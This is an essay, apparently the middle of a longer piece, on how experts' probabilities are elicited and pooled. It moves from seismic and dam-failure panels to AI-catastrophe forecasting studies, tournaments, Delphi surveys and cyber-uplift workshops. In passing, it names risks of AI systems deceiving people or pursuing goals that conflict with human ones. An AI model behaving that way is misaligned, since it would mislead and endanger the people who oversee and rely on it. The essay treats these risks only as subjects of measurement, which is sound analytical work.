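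The committee wanted the views that seismologists as a community would hold if all of them had taken part in the study. A survey wouldn't be enough, because most seismologists haven't studied the site. The organisers therefore ask each expert for her own view and then for her estimate of the informed community's views. They also try to ensure that the experts have the same data and know one another's reasoning, so that it makes sense to weight their views equally.

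The committee's aim matters most when one expert's opinion is far from the others'. In an earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that opinion a fifth of the total weight. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, Budnitz and colleagues would let the organiser give it a weight of one hundredth.

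They say the same principles apply to flood risk, so the dam owner could try this too. If one dam engineer in a hundred would side with the fifth engineer and the rest would agree with the other four, the probability is 0.99 × 1.5% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 1.8%. But a National Academies review panel called the original guidance's claimed generality "more apparent than real", because concern for nuclear plants had influenced it so strongly.

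The field's view can differ sharply from what the best argument supports, because a faithful picture of informed opinion includes any mistake that most informed people make. Budnitz and colleagues treat an expert as an outlier only if he can't support his opinion with data or reasoning that satisfies the others. If the other four engineers dismiss the cloudy water as the result of rain, the fifth is an outlier and the answer is 1.8%. If they work through the ratio, they might move close to 13%.

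The current guidance is stricter about what to include. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), a team should cover the range of "technically defensible interpretations". It should leave out an interpretation it considers indefensible rather than give it a small weight to look inclusive. A team that considered the intensity XII forecast indefensible would now give it zero weight. The Commission also warns experts not to overestimate an event's likelihood because there is a "good story" for it. That warning applies to the fifth engineer's account of clay washing out through a drain, although the account may be true.

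The Commission says that classical elicitation, unlike its own approach, assumes experts arrive with answers that "simply need to be extracted". That is unfair to the Sheffield method, where the discussion is supposed to change what the experts think.

### Good enough for the decision

Lawrence Phillips proposed a more modest standard. In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), a model is "requisite" if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who have the problem build the model with an analyst and develop it further if they feel uneasy about its results. They stop when further testing gives them no new intuitions.

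*Requisite decision modelling* describes a company choosing between an old product that the government might ban and an improved one that might lose customers to rivals using microchips. The new product ranked higher in the model. The directors then made the assumptions increasingly pessimistic until the old product ranked higher, but by then none of them believed all the assumptions. So they had good grounds for choosing the new product without having to agree on every probability.

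The dam owner could use the same approach. These are the numbers that the different standards might support:

| Basis for the number | Probability of failure | Lower the reservoir? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fifth engineer alone, if he has by far the best record | 30% | Yes |
| The argument from the cloudy water | 13% | Yes |
| Plain average after a careful process | 7.2% | Yes |
| Median after an equally careful process | 2% | No |
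| The field's view | 1.8% | No |

Lowering the reservoir becomes the better choice once the probability that the dam is failing reaches 5%. An engineer who started at 1% would reach 5% if cloudy water were only about 5.2 times as likely at a failing dam as at a sound one. If all four sceptics accept a ratio of at least 6, the owner should lower the reservoir, and nobody needs to settle whether the probability is 7% or 30%.

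A number that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. An insurer setting a premium, for example, would care a great deal about the difference between 7% and 30%. A group may also run out of new intuitions because it is tired. French (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, argues that nobody can model the judgement that an analysis is requisite, or good enough for the decision, because one would then have to ask how good that model was, and so on without end.

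The standard also requires a decision. In *Introduction to Expert Judgement*, French separates cases with a known decision-maker from what he calls the textbook problem, in which experts address an issue before anyone has defined the decisions. A published probability that any reader might use resembles the textbook problem, so no one can say whether it is sufficient.

In *Whose Judgement?* (*Decision Analysis*, 2024), French argues that whose beliefs an analysis should express may differ between statistical, risk and decision analysis. An owner spending its own money could reasonably act on what it believes after hearing the panel. A regulator has more reason to want the field's view, because it has to justify an order to the owner and to everyone living downstream.

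For scientific research, French describes an imaginary "model scientist" whose probabilities the analyst constructs. The analyst may base them on the research team's beliefs, on accepted knowledge in the field or on a deliberate approximation to ignorance. French is wary of using the team's beliefs, because hopes for an impressive result could bias them. The prior distribution may not match what any real scientist knows. The real scientists study what the model scientist should conclude from the data, then draw their own inferences, much as people learn from a parable. Like the Sheffield method's impartial observer, the model scientist can be useful without having real beliefs.

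### Does a careful process create false authority?

A sceptic could object that a careful process lends authority to a baseless number. If five engineers know almost nothing about a dam, two days of training and discussion may not change that, but their 1.8% estimate will come with a long report and a list of distinguished names. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range of interpretations. It relies instead on the team following the process and on a peer-review panel confirming in a closing letter that it did. In health care, NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber, a publicly funded research group, says formal decision-making favours structured methods because they improve accountability and transparency, neither of which guarantees that a number is accurate.

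Winkler and colleagues reasonably reply that doing without elicitation doesn't remove the judgement. They argue that all scientific work involves expert judgement, often hidden in implicit assumptions. At the waste site with the brine, researchers put great effort into geology and hydrology, and only later considered the chance that people would disturb the waste, although this was likely to be the largest risk. If the dam owner consults nobody and leaves the reservoir full, they are still acting as if the probability were below 5%, and nobody else can check their reasoning.

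This justifies asking the engineers, but not publishing 1.8% on its own. An owner's private hunch persuades few other people, whereas a panel's figure can reach readers who have never heard of the drain or the engineer who said 30%. French wants analysts to make sure decision-makers know about all the remaining uncertainties, including those outside the model. Here the analysts should report that four engineers gave 1% or 2%, that one gave 30%, and that they disagreed about why the water was cloudy. The owner might then pay someone to test the drain after a dry week before deciding whether to spend £1 million.

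## What happened when experts discussed their probabilities of AI catastrophe?

The experts mostly stayed close to the probabilities they started with. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, had specialists and skilled generalists argue about AI risk for weeks or months, and the two sides finished far apart. A dam owner can have a drain tested, but nobody can run a test like that for a catastrophe in 2100. A probability that survives months of argument may not be one the expert held beforehand, because people also stick to numbers they have just made up.

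### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised a training module that had improved accuracy in a randomised trial. It said participants would forecast alone and then work in teams, writing explanations meant to change other people's minds. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

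These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | about 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe was defined as the death of about a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

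Participants may have argued less than planned. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If few people read the other side's arguments closely, the lack of movement in their probabilities is weak evidence of how firmly they held their views.

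### Eight weeks of closer argument

The institute's next project dealt with much of this problem. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. They read background material, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

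The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives each group's median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' probabilities shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its own. In relative terms the gap hardly closed, since the concerned group's odds went from about 330 times the skeptics' to about 210 times. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project.

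The participants looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute also mentions a prediction that learning the answer to one of the best of these in 2030 would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 points between the groups by about one point, though this narrowing did not happen in the study itself.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. They also agreed about a good deal. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force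 shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

Someone who expects that change in 2450 has a reason to give a low probability of catastrophe by 2100, even if she has never put a number on it. But she is much less likely to have had a credence about existential catastrophe as the organisers defined it. Their definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. When the organisers asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1%, about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe. The two answers are consistent, because humanity could recover from losing 60% of its population. Still, a skeptic who arrived thinking only that "AI risk is very low" would have had to work out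 both probabilities.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. Rosenberg and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the journal version of the AI project.

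### Three rounds with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, the forerunner of IDEA, to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they thought it might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

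Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The average was about 17% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. With precautions, these two averages fell to 12% and 9%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

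The figures are much higher than the tournament's partly because "catastrophic" covers much more. More than a million deaths would count, as would $100 billion in losses or a worldwide loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial run because some of the risks were already costing more than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments, using a threshold of about 800 million deaths, had produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

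Saeri and colleagues' main results are averages, so they don't show how far anyone moved on catastrophe between rounds. The experts' comments show that some reconsidered other answers. One raised a rating of how vulnerable education is from "minimally" to "highly" after reading what others had written. But in later rounds the form came filled in with each expert's earlier answers, so someone who left a number unchanged may have carefully reconsidered it or may just have wanted to finish.

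The mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, one of the 24 risks, shows how easily a form can produce a probability. The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk as described was nothing. Saeri and colleagues left the result out of their main charts and warn against taking it as a judgement of the risk's importance. Yet they report an average probability of catastrophe of at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, including this one.

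The five levels may have helped to produce that 5%. In O'Hagan's exercise on Olympic medals, the answers fitted a formula that gave a weight of 0.28 to an even spread across the categories and the rest to people's own beliefs. An even spread over five levels would put 20% on "catastrophic". With the same weight, an expert who saw no chance of catastrophe would answer 5.6%, and one who believed 1% would answer about 6.3%. Nobody has shown that AI experts are affected this strongly, and Fox and Clemen found a weaker effect among people who knew more. The organisers could test for the effect by merging the three mildest levels into one for a random half of the panel. Under the formula, the expert who believed 1% would then answer about 10%.

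A few high answers can raise a mean, as in the earthquake studies. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a mean of 10% may not be close to what a typical expert thought.

The researchers describe their figures as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But according to a headline in the public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. The word "carry" makes the probability sound like a property of the risk, when it is an average of points that experts placed in boxes.

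### What the studies borrowed from established procedures

All three studies resemble IDEA more than they resemble the Sheffield method or Cooke's model:

| Step | Tournament | Adversarial collaboration | Delphi study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual first answers (Sheffield, IDEA) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct discussion (Sheffield, IDEA) | Yes, largely in writing | Yes, online and by video | No, anonymous comments only |
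| Individual answers after feedback (IDEA) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on an impartial observer's view (Sheffield) | No | No | No |
| Weights from seed questions (Cooke) | No, medians by group | No, medians by group | No, plain averages |

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration took past accuracy into account by recruiting superforecasters. But the organisers reported the two groups side by side without weighting them, so a reader can't tell from the tournament alone whether to use 0.38% or 3% for extinction from AI. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all short-term, have known answers so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

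The 22 participants were also not asked what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to them for eight weeks. A formula helps little when opinions are this far apart. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 1.7%, and neither group believes either number. A Sheffield facilitator would have had to get both sides to agree on which arguments deserved more weight, which they had failed to do in two months.

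### The newest panel results

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the wave of May and June 2026, the panelists gave probabilities that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians for two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

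| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. To get one number, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. For example, if rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the figure for 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

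Who the experts are and how they answer can affect the estimate as much as such assumptions. The tournament's experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100. In 2026 the LEAP experts gave 15%, even when they assumed rapid progress in AI. The two groups were made up of different people, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more optimistic.

The contrast with the Delphi study is stranger. The LEAP experts' median probability was 62% that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a probability of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. Their definition also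 counted harms such as the loss of privacy, and their figure was a mean, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is hard to believe that both panels were reporting the same well-formed belief about the next five years.

LEAP also provides rare evidence of how stable forecasts are over a longer period. In the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. They answered again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

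Nine months is long enough for many people to forget what they wrote, so this is better evidence of a stable opinion than a single completed form. But one point is a large change on this scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and an expert who moved from 7.5 to 8.4 would count as unchanged. The share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them changed their minds about the most likely outcome.

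### How the question changed the answer

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, used three wordings of a question about extinction in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. Respondents got question versions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others got the same question with a limit of 100 years, and a third group gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause that outcome.

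Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. Some difference is reasonable because the questions aren't equivalent, but the first wording should have drawn the most answers above 10% because it is the broadest. It covers extinction from AI advances at any time and by any route, while the others specify a loss of control over AI systems or a limit of 100 years.

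The median answer to the broadest wording was 5%, so at most half of those respondents can have answered above 10%, and the 51.4% must come from one of the narrower questions. If it came from the question about losing control, a likely explanation is that naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine, much as listing starter motors on a fault tree would remind a mechanic of them. The wording wouldn't have had this effect on researchers who had already settled on a probability of extinction from AI.

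The tournament's team found a much larger effect when it asked members of the public about extinction in two formats. People who answered with odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered with percentages, which is the difference between 1 in 100 million and 1%. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that low-probability examples shown with the question had more influence than the odds format itself. Whether the examples or the format caused the gap, most of these people can't have had a settled credence that both formats measured with modest error.

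An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the reader who had raised the issue replied that a much smaller effect could still matter enormously. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, their 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

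The choice of answer ranges may matter too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They adapted the broad AI Impacts question, adding an assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Four of the seven start at 40% or higher, so people choosing at random would pick one of those four 57% of the time, and their answers would average 50%. Before the talk, 57% of the audience chose 40% or higher, and the average was 50.5%.

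This could be a coincidence, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more worried than most. But AI researchers who typed in their own numbers gave a median of 5%, and at Harvard everyone below 5% had to choose the same box. Giving half the audience a blank space instead of boxes would have shown how much of the difference came from the boxes.

Even a clear answer can be misreported. One early LEAP question depended on what other panelists would say, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the result as a plain probability of the event. The institute corrected it after readers objected.

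### Why people kept their numbers

The obvious interpretation is that participants had settled on their probabilities before they arrived. Someone who has argued about AI for ten years will have heard most of the arguments, and she has no reason to change her probability in response to one she has already taken into account. On this interpretation, the elicitation measured probabilities that participants already held, and the measurement was repeatable.

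But she might equally have come up with her first number on the day and then defended it. The tournament paid people to write persuasive explanations, and abandoning a forecast is awkward after spending a week explaining why it is right. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues also found that participants were strongly attached to their first answers, some of which they had reached by drawing a straight line through past data.

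The Harvard survey gives some idea of how often new numbers survive. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people before and after the hour-long event:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

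So people don't automatically defend a number they made up an hour ago. Suppose the newcomers represent people with fresh numbers and the experts represent people with settled ones. Then someone with a settled number is twice as likely to keep it as someone with a fresh one (80% against 40%). If we initially thought a person's number was equally likely to be settled or fresh, seeing her keep it would raise the probability that it was settled from 50% to 67%.

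That is probably too generous. The Harvard audience answered anonymously and gave no reasons, so they could easily change their answers, while tournament participants had to argue for theirs. If defending a number in writing made 75% of newcomers keep it, the 67% would fall to about 52%. There were also only ten self-described experts, and the answer ranges were so wide that someone could move from 62% to 78% without choosing a different one.

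A third possibility, which seems likelier to me for many participants, is that they had held a stable attitude for years without putting a number on it. In the tournament, people who gave higher probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This could reflect a general belief that civilisation is fragile, or a habit of using the higher part of the scale. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. An attitude like that could keep someone's answer "very low" through 80 hours of debate. It wouldn't explain why they wrote 0.1% rather than 0.01%, and the test with odds suggests that the form can strongly affect that choice.

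### Who had a number already?

Some people certainly had a credence before anyone invited them to these studies. The philosopher Toby Ord had published an estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, and Joe Carlsmith had published one for the period before 2070. A reader commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compares that survey's answers with both estimates. Ord and Carlsmith may have built their numbers too, but a prior credence only has to predate the invitation. An organiser could compare such a person's published estimate with the answer she gives in private, provided that both concern the same event and period.

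Other participants may have already had probabilities that they hadn't published. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement often discuss the probability of AI catastrophe. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration came largely through the same network. Any skeptic who had taken part in the tournament would also have arrived with a probability, though the tournament may have led them to form it.

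A nuclear weapons specialist or a superforecaster new to AI is much less likely to have had probabilities for the tournament's AI questions before being asked. One participant noted that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, longer than it should take to report an existing belief. In the Delphi study, hardly anyone can have already had a probability that environmental harm from AI would reach the fifth level of a new severity scale by 2030 if governments took pragmatic precautions.

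None of these studies reports what participants thought before they were invited, so we can't tell which of them already had settled credences. The tournament's organisers may have data close to this. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked applicants to answer questions about their views on existential risk before the organisers chose anyone. If the form asked for the probability of AI catastrophe, applicants answered before the training and the team discussions. But they knew what they were applying for, and their chance of winning a $2,000 prize rose with the accuracy of some of their answers, so they had a reason to work out a number for the application.

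Asking experts when they don't expect a debate would give a better baseline. An organiser could include one question about AI catastrophe in a long general survey of scientists, with a box for "I have no particular number in mind". Six months later, she could invite a random half of them to a structured elicitation and ask the other half the same question again without discussion. If those who had given a number gave about the same one again, and the answers of those who had ticked the box depended on whether they took part in the elicitation, she would know which experts already had a probability to report.

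## Can AI risk probabilities be tied to questions that get answered?

So far, AI risk probabilities can be tied only loosely to questions that get answered. Organisers can score people on AI forecasts that can be checked within a few years, or split a catastrophe into steps and check some of those. But people's accuracy on short-term questions has had almost no relationship with the probability they give to catastrophe, and the steps that matter most usually lack data.

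### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

The 2022 persuasion tournament, in which experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%, also asked short-term questions that could serve as seeds. Four of the resolved ones concern what AI systems would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

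| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes clearly aren't independent, since language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four. Counted as a single surprise, the outcomes favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

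Weighting the two groups in these proportions would raise their average probability of extinction from AI from 1.7% unweighted to 2.3% with the smaller ratio or 3.0% with the larger one. A weighted average can't fall outside the range the groups gave, so weighting can't help if both are badly wrong.

The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in climate technology too, and there it made their forecasts worse. Plants that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. A general tendency to expect change could explain both the experts' good forecasts on AI and their bad ones on carbon capture.

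The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their long-term forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were no more likely than inaccurate ones to give high or low probabilities of catastrophe. The accuracy scores combined questions on all subjects, and scores based on AI questions alone might have given a different result.

Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. This is a problem for using such questions as seeds, because a rule that always predicts no change would give human extinction a probability of zero every year and score perfectly in every year before an extinction.

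### Does skill at forecasting AI progress carry over?

More recent forecasts show the same underestimate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

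Some of the misses were large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Even in summer 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem within the year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

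Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so this is a less systematic test than the tournament. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. But someone who had learned in early 2025 how fast AI would improve at mathematics might well have raised her forecast of job losses too, making that forecast less accurate.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about people with excellent records. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a description of what 2026 would look like. He correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. He was wrong that the internet would split into ideological camps, and he overestimated how much AI propaganda would surge. Nardo argues that how AI goes will increasingly depend on matters such as how the public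 responds to warning signs and whether the United States and China negotiate, which nobody can predict by extending a trend line.

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires forecasting both when AI will become capable enough to cause one and what will happen after that. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). Their final probabilities of existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. If such a catastrophe requires AI that capable, the probability given such AI is roughly 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12/90) and 23% for the concerned group (20/88). Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once the technology exists. Even perfect forecasts of benchmark results would do little to resolve it, except where the two sides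 disagree about timing. Timing matters because AI that arrives in 2035 has much longer to cause a catastrophe before 2100 than AI that arrives in 2095.

A forecaster's record on AI progress has some relevance to her estimate of the risk. If the past two years badly surprised her, she may have the wrong picture of how AI develops, and that picture probably affects her view of the dangers. Her surprise is a reason to reconsider her probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't determine what the new number should be.

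### What Cooke's weights would need

To weight people's probabilities of catastrophe by Cooke's method, an organiser would need seed questions that resemble the question about catastrophe and are reasonably independent of each other, which rules out a list of benchmarks that all rise together.

Better seed questions would cover the later parts of the story. An organiser could ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the number of serious AI incidents that companies will report next year, or of the number of days a company will take to withdraw a model after discovering a dangerous fault. Someone who does well on such questions knows something about how institutions cope when AI goes wrong. But the answers would come from a world in which institutions mostly do cope, and the dispute is about whether they would still cope with far more capable systems.

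The probabilities are also too small to test easily. Suppose one person gives 3% and another gives 0.38% to each of a series of comparable, independent disasters, and none of them happens. Each uneventful case favours the lower figure by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, so it would take around 112 cases to favour it by 20 to 1. Ordinary seed questions can show that someone's 90% ranges are far too narrow, but they provide very little evidence about whether her 3% should have been 0.3%.

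More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The answer will be evidence about AI progress, but this is another question about capability.

### Splitting a risk into steps

An analyst can also try to tie the risk itself to measurements, instead of scoring people. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has done this for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) took one step of an imagined attack on a large company, the step in which criminals have to develop and deploy malicious software. They asked experts how much an AI model would raise the criminals' chance of success, given the hardest task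 it could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, a rough measure of its difficulty.

The researchers used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop. They told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. For each of five puzzles, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five minutes to discuss in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. Of the 20 people invited, nine took part and seven finished. The researchers then excluded two who had misinterpreted the question, so the answers for the three hardest puzzles come from five people.

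These are the group averages, calculated from the individual answers that the researchers published:

| Fastest human time | Group A, before discussion | Group A, after | Group B, before discussion | Group B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
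| 330 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

Group B's 42% comes from one person who answered 75% and then changed it to 30%, presumably because they had misread the question. Otherwise the two groups started close together and ended 34 percentage points apart. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles were too tidy to show much about real attacks.

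Discussion seems to have produced some of this gap. On the 244-minute puzzle, the members of Group A privately answered 40%, 55% and 60%, then moved to 55%, 60% and 60% after discussion, and the difference between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. One member of Group B wrote, before answering the last question, that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. This person was adopting, during the workshop, a rule for turning puzzles into probabilities. However, the organisers didn't assign people to groups at random, and there were so few people that the groups may have differed from the start.

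The supplied 25% baseline also influenced the answers. One expert answered 25.1% and others 25.5%, which look like the baseline plus a token amount. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had made them feel they should raise their answer each time. Even from people who had no view, this form would tend to produce a rising curve that starts just above 25%.

Although anyone can check whether a model solves a puzzle and how long the human teams took, nobody in the study could check the 25% or any of the answers about criminals. Murray and colleagues call this distance between test results and real harm the "inference gap", and they say building more puzzles of the same kind won't close it. They recommend uplift studies instead, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

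### From one step to a whole attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went on to model nine complete kinds of attack. In each model, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product:

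P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given step 2) × …

Nine experts, out of 43 approached, answered questions about one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. In each of two rounds, they had to make as many as 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. They spent weeks on the task, a clear improvement on the pilot's 15 minutes per puzzle, but some answers were still odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

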